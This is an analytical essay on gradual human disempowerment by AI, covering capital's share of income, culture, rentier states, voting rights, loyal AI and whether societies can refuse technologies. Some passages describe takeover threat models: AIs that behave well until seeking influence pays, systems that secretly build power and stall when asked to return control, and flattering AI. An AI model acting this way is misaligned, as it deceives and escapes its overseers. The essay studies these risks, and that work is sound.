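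The cost of necessities could triple if owners of AI wanted the same land and energy for data centres and solar farms that people needed for homes and food. AI would also make farming and building cheaper, so this competition would have to outweigh those savings. For the higher prices to make workers poor, the workers would also have to lack other income. In the last column they are short by 30, which is 3% of total output. A government could cover that with a small tax, so mass poverty in such a rich economy would require a political failure as well as an economic one.

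Kulveit and colleagues also worry that companies might stop producing what people need because human customers had become such a small part of the market. This is less convincing on its own, because the workers in the example still spend as much as before and companies already serve many small markets. Supplies would be at risk mainly if other buyers offered more for the same land, energy or materials.

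Companies could abandon ordinary customers and still have buyers for their products. An AI company can buy chips from a manufacturer that buys robots and electricity, while governments buy weapons and rich owners pay for expeditions to Mars. An economy can grow for a long time on that kind of spending, without most people as customers.

### Could people live from what they own?

Davidson (2025) replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI does all the work but can't own anything, whatever it earns belongs to people. If AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax them heavily. Humanity as a whole would then still have the income, and with it the power to decide what the economy produces. Davidson accepts that most of this income would probably go to a small number of people.

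*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains how automation could raise capital's share of income. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Similarly, when owners accumulated more machines in the past, each extra machine earned less, while the workers needed to run them could earn more. This kept capital's share of income between 20% and 40% in rich countries. If robots can run the machines, extra capital stays useful without extra workers, and capital's share rises towards 100%.

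Most people don't own enough to benefit much. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022, even through funds. The poorer half has about half its wealth in property, mostly homes. Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or computer chips, so they expect its owner to gain little.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality after full automation might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved and invested equally well. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

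*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar argument, that if AI gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes will grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth will stop changing. Trammell and Patel think wealth would instead become more unequal, because rich people save more and can invest in private companies that most people can't buy shares in. Either way, people who started with nothing could no longer work their way up.

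Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even the owners of capital would keep their power. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats had most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players in many countries, often without a political revolution. The best returns came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and the people who founded these businesses kept much of the profit. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital in the same way, and expects AI systems to build up their own wealth.

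Even a small loss to newcomers adds up. If the original owners lose a fraction *e* of their share in each round of growth, then after *n* rounds they have

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

of the total. At 1% per round, they lose half their share in about 69 rounds. At 10%, they lose half in about seven. Fast growth makes the rounds shorter. The original owners may still get richer the whole time, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy can be worth more each year.

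But this formula assumes that the newcomers keep what they gain. The factory owners who displaced the aristocracy could legally own factories. Trammell and Patel argue that this turnover would stop once entrepreneurs were AI systems, because somebody would own those systems. Their argument seems stronger as long as people can prevent AI from owning property, either directly or through companies that no person really controls. Millidge also sees little economic reason to build fully independent AI systems, which makes people less likely to lose ownership this way.

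The comparison with the aristocracy has another weakness. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* pointed out that aristocrats did not all share the same interests, and that humans don't either. An individual lord could profit from railways even as lords in general lost influence. Millidge also expects most people's lives to improve during the change, so the argument mainly supports relative disempowerment.

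Millidge's stronger point is that people could keep the income from capital without keeping much influence. Someone who owns a few shares through an index fund collects the dividends but has almost no say in how the companies operate. If AI systems ran those companies, shareholders would understand even less of what was happening.

People whose labour is worth nothing would also depend more on the state to protect their income. A worker who loses their savings in a fraud can still earn a living, but someone who can't earn a wage may never recover from one bad investment or confiscation.

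### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Songs, recipes, religions and political ideas compete for attention, and the ones that people pass on survive. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which has limited how much harm they could do. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members don't have children, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. If AI systems created, recommended and discussed most of what people read and watched, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined everyone who believed it.

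AI has already helped a cultural pattern to spread, in one minor case. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and both the posts and the articles entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even Llama 3.1, a model from another company, produces Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread largely because people found it entertaining and shared it, and the character did little harm.

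Davidson replies that if people keep most of the money, they can decide what kind of culture to pay for. People who let AI entertainment dominate their lives would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well. This copying would probably correct some problems, but it works slowly, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change. The culture people grow up in also shapes what they are willing to pay for, so if AI produces most of that culture, their preferences are no longer an independent check on it.

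*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the "entry point of the disempowerment spiral". It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but supports this with a book chapter from 2014. In later experiments, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months around the 2020 American election. The users saw different content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

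Such an experiment could miss society-wide effects, such as politicians changing what they say to suit the algorithm. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also showed that AI can persuade people better than human experts can in a short text conversation. So there is good evidence that AI can change people's minds, but the idea that it could shift a whole culture away from what is good for people is still conjecture.

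People could lose cultural influence while they still hold all the important jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. A newspaper editor in such a team might let a chatbot choose the stories and write the headlines. The editor would still have the job, but the chatbot's choices would determine which news the paper presented as important.

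Humans could lose power in relative terms even while human culture flourishes as a small part of a much larger one. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but who have little cultural influence on the states they live in.

### What a government needs people for

Governments need people to provide money, enforce the law and run the administration. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied about 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, and most of the rest came from people's pay and spending. Governments that depend on this money have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. They would have less reason to do so if AI companies paid most of the tax.

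Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. An automated army might obey whoever controlled it. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI surveillance could also let a government detect and stop protests before they grew. Politicians might come to rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. Elections could continue, but voters and ministers would have less effect on what the government did.

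Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shares part of this concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that democracy rests on the economy needing the population as a whole, and may stop working if people lose this leverage. He worries most about a few extremely rich people controlling policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output in the Gilded Age, and by January 2026 Elon Musk's was already a larger share. Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars.

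There is historical evidence that elites share power when they are afraid. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that between 1820 and 1938, European countries tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was greater. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance for workers while banning the socialist party that was competing for their support.

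It also explains why a frightened elite could grant people the vote as well as payments. It can promise money and stop paying once the danger has passed. The right to vote is harder to take back, so it lets people turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. If this is right, people who had lost their bargaining power might keep their political rights for a long time, though we can't tell from the history how long.

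A government's fear of revolt is different from its need for people's work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan's research to argue that states built public schools because they depended on their citizens. But Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience, because they feared what people might do to them. An automated police force could remove that fear even if the economy still needed some workers.

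Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep power after full automation because power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. Technology may let more people do serious damage, for example by engineering viruses. They hope societies can find a safer way to spread "real power" widely, much as people who no longer do physical work can stay fit at the gym. But a government whose citizens could each do enormous damage would have a strong reason to watch them all, and AI would help it do so.

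### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they live on rents from oil or other resources. Many of these countries have done worse than their neighbours, a pattern known as the resource curse. Some writers on AI expect a similar "intelligence curse", in which a ruler or company whose income came from AI would gain little by educating or employing people, and so might neglect them.

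Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently such rulers can behave. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle took the oil money. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, therefore wrongly claims that most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty.

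Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared these two countries, argue that oil-rich rulers become generous when they face a serious threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south of the country. The argument fits the European evidence on voting rights and raises the same worry. If AI made rebellion hopeless, future rulers might have no need to be as generous as Qaboos was.

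Norway is the most encouraging case. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a national fund, or over $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not.

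Norwegians still had to work, however. They provide most of the other 70% of the government's revenue, and they staff its army, courts and oil platforms. So Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share a huge windfall fairly, but it isn't evidence about whether citizens would keep control of a state that didn't need them.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross argued in 2001 that it does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and started keeping most of the profits. If they are right, the effect of AI on democracy may depend heavily on whether its profits go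 to the government, to private companies or directly to citizens.

AI could be worse for ordinary people than oil, because oil eventually runs out and even the richest oil state needs people to guard and govern it. But these differences make it harder to learn about AI from oil. The research supports the modest conclusion that rulers who don't need taxpayers can neglect them, and that institutions and the threat of revolt affect whether they do.

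### Would voters keep their power?

Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that people lose power when nobody needs their work. Most of them have stopped working, yet they vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. If everyone retired, people might keep their political power in the same way.

Redistribution could become easier. Trammell and Patel note that governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. The main difficulty is that owners can move their capital to countries with lower taxes, and robot factories could operate almost anywhere.

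Pensioners show that people whose work isn't needed can keep their power when the rest of society's work is needed. They live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If a government stopped paying pensions, these workers could strike, and the civil servants and police officers needed to enforce the decision might refuse. After full automation, nobody would be able to strike on pensioners' behalf.

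Voters wouldn't necessarily lose their power at once. Politicians and judges obey election results partly because they believe they should, and people who grew up in a democracy would run the first automated governments. Such beliefs could persist for generations, but nobody knows how long they would last if governments could ignore voters without consequences for themselves.

Kuwait may be the closest existing case. Oil pays for most of the state, foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the government. Yet Kuwait has had an elected parliament with real power to question and remove ministers for most of the time since 1963, which shows that voters can matter in a state that gets little of its money from them. In May 2024, however, the emir suspended parliament for up to four years. Kuwaitis lost much of their political influence but kept their public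 jobs and free health care. The immediate reason for the suspension was years of deadlock between parliament and the government, so oil is at most part of the explanation.

Voters could also keep their formal rights but lose the power that goes with them. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though the King doesn't set the taxes or decide how to spend them. But English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed in 1649, and James II fled in 1688. The comparison shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that people would give up that power without noticing.

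Davidson thinks presidents and the heads of AI companies would notice, because they would have AI advisers to warn them, and that they would be few enough to coordinate. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group, unless the AI systems are misaligned. Most people would still lose influence under such a group, whether or not the outcome counts as an existential catastrophe.

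### When one loss leads to another

People often expect the economy, the state and culture to keep each other in check, as when governments regulate companies or voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and governments can also influence whoever is supposed to check them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly use its profits to lobby for weaker rules, and then earn more under those rules.

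80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how people could begin to lose power through decisions that benefit those who make them. A financial firm might use AI to trade better than its rivals, or a politician might use AI advice to win an election, and their competitors would copy them. Later, a company's board might overrule its AI and see the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. Officials who want to change a public service might find that they don't understand the systems running it. By then, nobody may be left who can do the work without AI.

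Fixing one problem can also make another worse. In the earlier example, a tax of 3% of output would cover the gap between workers' wages and the cost of their necessities. But the people who received the money would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would rely on the state to make up for their lost economic influence. If AI companies also had strong influence over the state, the government could cut these payments before other spending.

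Whether this becomes a spiral depends on how strongly each loss leads to others. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy. This weakens their influence over the state and culture, which costs them a further 5 points in the economy, then 2.5, and so on. If each round is a fraction *g* of the one before, an initial loss *L* grows to

*L* / (1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is less than 1. Here *g* is one half and the total loss is 20 points, which is serious but limited. If *g* were 1 or more, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Nobody has measured *g*, and it could change as AI improved.

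It could also be negative, if losing influence made people fight to get it back. Tobacco is an example here as well. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, but only about 11% do today, because doctors, courts and voters eventually overcame the industry's influence. They could partly because the country didn't depend on tobacco companies for its doctors, judges or news, but it might depend on AI companies for all three.

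The history of voting rights suggests that people win lasting protections while others still need or fear them. If so, people could most easily secure a share of AI's profits, or a say in how governments use AI, before their work lost its value. But they would have the least reason to hurry then, because their wages might still be rising.

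## Is this a separate risk from catastrophe?

If people failed to secure such protections in time, they could end up with as little say over the future as if AI systems had seized power. Many researchers already work on preventing a takeover, and their work may cover gradual disempowerment if it is the same risk unfolding more slowly. But gradual disempowerment could differ from a takeover in its cause, its outcome or what would prevent it. Even if the outcome were the same, the measures that prevent a takeover might not prevent gradual disempowerment.

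### Does an AI have to rebel?

In the usual takeover story, a highly capable AI has goals that conflict with what people want, and it deceives or overpowers anyone who tries to stop it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, this would require an AI that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability harmfully, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

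Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to have harmful tendencies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI, because companies, voters and governments would each have reasons to rely more on AI and less on people.

Part of this idea goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI will make society much better at getting what it can measure. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevents, and an AI trained to reduce the number of reports might discourage people from reporting crimes. If AI pursued targets like this everywhere, the world could look more and more successful by these measures while people lost the ability to steer it. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a "bang",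 in which training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence because this helps them score well. These systems behave well for as long as it benefits them, and control breaks down suddenly when it no longer does.

Christiano's "whimper" scenario requires a kind of misalignment, in which AI pursues the measured target instead of what people really want, but it doesn't require AI to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI did what its designers intended.

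*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. For example, if AI-generated propaganda had destroyed trust in elections and automated attacks had made banks and power grids unreliable, society might collapse in a financial crisis it would otherwise have survived.

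Researchers usually treat propaganda and surveillance as ethical or social problems, separate from human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. If Kasirzadeh is right, Hinton and Gebru may be worried about different stages of the same process.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative path still ends in collapse, as in Forster's story about the Machine. On Kulveit and colleagues' path, banks and power grids might work better than ever while people lost their say in how to run them. A society could therefore become very resilient to the disasters that worry Kasirzadeh and still disempower its citizens.

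The nearest official term is "passive loss of control", which the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses for situations in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In active loss of control, the AI systems undermine human control. The 2026 edition mentions the passive kind in a footnote to its section on loss of control and then discusses only the active kind.

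*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis to AI, lists the contrast between active and passive separately from the contrast between quick and accumulative. Combining them gives four possibilities:

| | Sudden | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems act against people | A takeover | AI systems secretly build up money and influence over decades |
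| No AI system acts against people | Automated armies turn a border clash into a war that nobody ordered | Gradual disempowerment |

The two slow paths would be hard to tell apart at the time, because in both, people hand over more decisions every year and the results are good. The difference would appear only if people asked for control back. AI systems that were secretly building influence would resist or stall, while obedient ones would comply, though people might no longer be able to do the work.

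Gradual disempowerment therefore has a different cause from a takeover, at least in principle. Critics mainly dispute whether this cause could disempower everyone unless misaligned AI also contributed.

### Can people live well and still lose their potential?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of futures still open to us. Extinction closes off all of them. A permanent dystopia would also count. Ord described dystopias that nobody wants but people can't coordinate to escape, that a small group forces on everyone else, or that most people want because they don't realise how much better things could be.

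Gradual disempowerment could lead to all of these. Competition between companies and states might trap everyone in a world that nobody chose, or the owners of AI might impose their preferences on everyone else. In the comfortable version, which is the one most people want, AI systems keep people healthy, rich and entertained, and eventually nobody minds that they no longer decide anything important.

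Ord's account seems to rule out a gradual catastrophe because, as Kasirzadeh points out, he understood a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But a slow process can also have a decisive moment. Someone drifting towards a waterfall passes a point beyond which they can't row back, even if the water there is calm. For a society, that point would be the last day on which people could still take back control, and it might pass unnoticed.

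*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point of no return part of its definition of permanent human disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and permanently lost any realistic way to regain it. The paper distinguishes this from both extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and argues that it could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous.

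To have meaningful influence in this sense, people need institutions through which they can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI. They don't need to supervise every decision or understand every machine. If an AI set a country's interest rates for fifty years, but parliament could replace it after any election and still had economists who could do the job, the country would only have delegated the task. Kuwaitis lost much of their influence when the emir suspended parliament, but they may get it back, so their loss wouldn't count as permanent.

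Requiring the loss of control to be permanent stops people from calling every worrying trend an existential risk, but it also makes the risk very hard to observe. A society that has failed to regain control for a century might still regain it in the next. Proof that the loss was permanent would come too late to be useful, but researchers can check whether the means of recovery are disappearing, for instance whether anyone can still run a service without AI.

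The definition also affects how to add up the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery | catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" here means a civilisation-scale disaster such as a war or a takeover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 20% chance that humanity never recovers if one happens, and a 3% chance that people permanently lose their influence without one. The total chance of a permanent loss is then (10% × 20%) + 3% = 5%. Counting only catastrophes would give 2%, which amounts to assuming that the probability of gradual disempowerment is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these probabilities.

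Narayanan thinks a loss can be a catastrophe without being permanent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he considers a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people. He calls this "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He also criticises people who treat this future as inevitable and hope alignment will make it safe, because he thinks they have given up on preventing it.

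Whether such companies would violate dignity depends on how dignity is defined, but Narayanan's point about democracy doesn't depend on that definition. If voters can't influence the companies that run the economy, they have lost something important even if the companies treat them well. That could be a very serious wrong without being an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, because a later government might still be able to ban AI from owning companies.

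Someone who thinks only welfare counts would see no loss in the comfortable version of disempowerment, where AI managers give people longer and happier lives than elected politicians could. Davidson comes close to this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, although he also cares about what people would have wanted. He argues that it matters whether decisions are good for people, not whether people make them. He thinks humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI that is better motivated and more capable.

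Even if only welfare counts, influence can be valuable as insurance. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each decade that a society run by AI begins to neglect its people. If they can't correct the neglect, the chance that they are still living well after a thousand years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they can correct nine out of ten such failures, the chance is about 90%. This calculation leaves out the harm that people do with their influence, such as starting wars. If human influence causes more failures than it corrects, someone who cares only about welfare should want to give it up.

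Whether a comfortable humanity without influence would have lost its potential depends on what "potential" means. If it includes people's ability to choose their own future, they would have lost it. Kulveit and colleagues seem to assume this meaning, since they count even relative disempowerment as a loss of potential. If potential means only how good the future could be, the answer depends on what the AI systems did with their power.

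Permanent disempowerment is a different outcome from extinction, but it doesn't distinguish gradual disempowerment from a takeover, because both can lead to it. An AI that seized power might also keep people alive and comfortable, perhaps because doing so required few of its resources.

### Wouldn't a loyal AI warn us?

Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to prevent gradual disempowerment. One objection is that if everyone had an AI that truly served them, it would warn them of the disempowerment and help them stop it.

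Davidson develops this reply in the most detail, though he describes his post as rough notes from a couple of days' reading. He argues that presidents and the heads of AI companies would see the danger and coordinate. This assumes that alignment is solved, so that their AI advisers are truthful. He adds that these few dozen people would deal with each other repeatedly, so each would have a reason to keep agreements, and that AI could help them negotiate and check compliance.

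Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe due to misalignment.

He also doubts that AI would remain only slightly misaligned for long. In the most distinctive version of the thesis, AI is safe enough not to seize power but still doesn't quite serve people's interests. Society could then put millions of AIs to work researching the remaining flaws, thinking much faster than humans. If these AIs were reasonably well aligned, they would probably make their successors better. If they were sabotaging the work, the risk would again be an AI takeover. He allows for a third possibility, that the AIs aren't sabotaging anything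 but alignment remains hard.

Another version of the reply relies on corrigibility. A corrigible AI accepts correction from people and doesn't try to prevent it. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem corrigibility would solve. Corrigibility would help people take back decisions they had delegated. But an AI that accepts correction from the company that owns it won't necessarily accept it from the company's customers, or from citizens who want to change how the company behaves.

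David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, takes the objection seriously. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in January 2026, he called loyal and far-sighted AI "the biggest reason for hope". But he thinks people could receive excellent warnings and still fail to act on them together. His examples are the First World War, which he says people could see coming, and companies that become more bureaucratic even though everyone in them knows it.

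The war is a doubtful example, because many leaders in 1914 misjudged how long and terrible it would be. Truthful advisers might have changed those leaders' minds. Governments have also coordinated when the danger was clear. In 1987, they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available. Giving up AI that makes a country richer and militarily stronger would be much harder.

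Duvenaud's other worry is that governments might not allow people to have loyal AI. Nearly everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help terrorists build bombs, but an AI that helped citizens organise a very effective protest would threaten the government too. Officials might therefore keep fully obedient systems for themselves and restrict everyone else's. This worry is more convincing than the war example. But it also supports part of Davidson's argument, because citizens whose AI secretly or openly serves the government don't have aligned AI, and the people who control the government keep their power.

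Companies might not offer truthful AI either. Davidson imagines a market in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and AI companies come to believe their own reassurances. When a few people with more honest systems raise the alarm, everyone else takes it as an attack. A study by Sharma and colleagues gives this some support, since Claude's users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them. Davidson found his scenario more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks that AI companies' staff would have strong reasons to want the truth, and that AI which has to be truthful on questions people can check may also be truthful on others.

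### When every AI obeys its owner

Duvenaud gives an example of how loyal AI could fail to help. Many people who make online videos know that clickbait is bad for their viewers and would rather make something better, but they lose their audience if they do. Giving each of them a loyal AI wouldn't change this, because the market would still reward clickbait.

Suppose there are two video makers, Ana and Ben, who would both prefer to make good videos. Ana's monthly income depends on what both of them do, and Ben's depends on it in the same way:

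| | Ben makes good videos | Ben makes clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes good videos | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Ana makes clickbait | $15,000 | $8,000 |

Ana's AI truthfully tells her that she will earn more from clickbait whatever Ben does, and Ben's AI tells him the same. If they both follow this advice, they each earn $8,000 instead of $10,000 and do work they dislike. Their viewers are also worse off, even though neither AI has lied or disobeyed.

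Loyal AIs could do better than this by proposing a deal. Ana and Ben each make good videos until the other cheats, and then switch to clickbait for good. Cheating gains $5,000 once, but loses $2,000 in every later month. If δ is how much a dollar next month is worth to them compared with a dollar now, neither will cheat as long as

5,000 ≤ 2,000 × δ / (1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 5/7, or about 0.71. Few people value next month's income at less than 71% of this month's, so the deal should hold. This is the kind of cooperation that Davidson expects from presidents and company heads.

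With a million video makers, the same deal would fail. Nobody would notice if one of them cheated, and the others wouldn't all switch to clickbait to punish the cheater. Newcomers would never have agreed to the deal. The video makers would need a rule that the platform or the government enforced. Loyal AI might therefore help small, powerful groups coordinate long before it helped the public do so, which would make concentrated power more likely.

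Viewers could also solve the problem by each using an AI to filter out videos they would later regret watching, because clickbait would then stop making money. This would work only if platforms allowed these filters and people wanted to use them. Someone who watches clickbait when tired may also switch off the filter then.

There is some evidence that AI agents can get stuck in situations like Ana and Ben's. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes documented cases of agents mismanaging shared resources because their individual incentives conflicted with the good of the group. It also notes that there is still little evidence about how groups of agents fail in real use.

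So far Ana and Ben are worse off, but they aren't disempowered. Suppose they next discover that channels grow faster when the AI also chooses the topics and publishes without asking. Everyone who wants to keep an audience hands over those decisions, and soon no human decides what the public watches. Ana can take her channel back at any time, but she will lose most of her viewers. If she instead tells her AI to compete as hard as possible and send her the profits, she keeps the income and gives up only her say over the videos.

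Her loss is real, but a legislature could still undo it by requiring human editors for every large channel. It would become permanent only if the people who could pass and enforce such a law had also lost their power. The example shows that obedient AI doesn't guarantee a result that anyone wants, but not that everyone would lose power for good. That would require something similar to happen to governments and armies, which are run by a few people who have far more to lose than an audience does.

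Much of the dispute therefore depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its owner wants, Kulveit and colleagues are right that aligning individual systems isn't enough. If an AI counts as aligned only when it helps bring about what people would collectively want, gradual disempowerment would be a failure of alignment almost by definition. Under either definition, a company that made its AI obedient would still not have solved the problem.

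Davidson's other alternative, that a few people keep power, doesn't remove the risk either. He accepts that this could happen without a coup, because the people at the top could let markets and competition weaken everyone else. A safeguard against coups, such as making sure that no single person can command an automated army, wouldn't stop a slower process in which every step was legal. For most people, then, gradual disempowerment has a different cause from a takeover and would need partly different safeguards. Davidson's argument is stronger for the small group at the top, who would probably lose power only if the AI were misaligned.

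### How a slow loss could lead to a sudden one

A gradual loss of power can also come before a sudden one. Duvenaud thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely continue until much of the military is automated and people have little connection to the state. After that, he expects a faster loss of power, such as a coup. Christiano's "bang" also happens in a society that already depends on automated systems, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, when people most need them.

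To stop a takeover, people have to notice it, understand what is happening, have the authority to act, and be able to manage without the AI after they switch it off. If each of these had a 90% chance of going well, independently of the others, people would stop about 66% of attempts. If gradual disempowerment lowered each chance to 60%, they would stop only about 13%. A moderate decline in skill, attention and authority could therefore make a takeover much more likely to succeed, even if the AI systems became no more dangerous.

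The ability to manage without AI may matter most. If no engineers can run a power grid by hand, a government that switches off the grid's AI also cuts power to hospitals. An AI acting to stay in control wouldn't have to use force, because people would be afraid to turn it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes researchers' concern that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, but calls effects on this scale "highly speculative". The studies of doctors and programmers suggest that supervisors can miss more errors when they stop doing the work, but nobody has measured whether this makes a whole society less able to regain control.

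Measures against one path can make the other worse. A government could reduce the chance of a takeover by letting only two or three closely watched companies run powerful AI, but it would then be much harder for anyone else to challenge those companies and the officials who watch them. Other measures help with both. Engineers who regularly practise running the grid without AI can switch the AI off in an emergency, and they also keep some bargaining power as long as the country might need them.

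## Could societies keep people in meaningful roles?

Keeping engineers in practice at running a power grid without AI costs money that full automation would save. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think societies can't turn down such savings for long. Other writers expect people to fight for their roles, and in November 2026 American voters showed they can defeat AI companies at the ballot box. But even if people win that fight, they will need measures to keep their roles meaningful, and all the current proposals have serious weaknesses.

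### Can societies refuse a technology?

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley. They argue that inventions appear once earlier discoveries make them possible, whoever is working on them. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Even societies with no contact developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency and standing armies, as the Spanish did.

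Governments have also failed to suppress useful technologies. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

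Barnett and colleagues conclude that societies may be able to delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, but can't give it up. They address two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries could easily do without nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas, whereas many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing could replace them. Cloning people would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, so in their view one generation of restraint proves little.

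The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because many countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to, although some of them rely on an ally's. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The explanation for cloning is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because we could say of any successful ban that the technology wasn't useful enough yet.

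Simultaneous inventions show that inventions are hard to prevent, but removing people from a job is a decision about how to use an invention. The historian Alex Roland says that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. For example, a society that legally requires a human judge regulates AI without giving it up. Barnett and colleagues accept that this kind of regulation may be possible.

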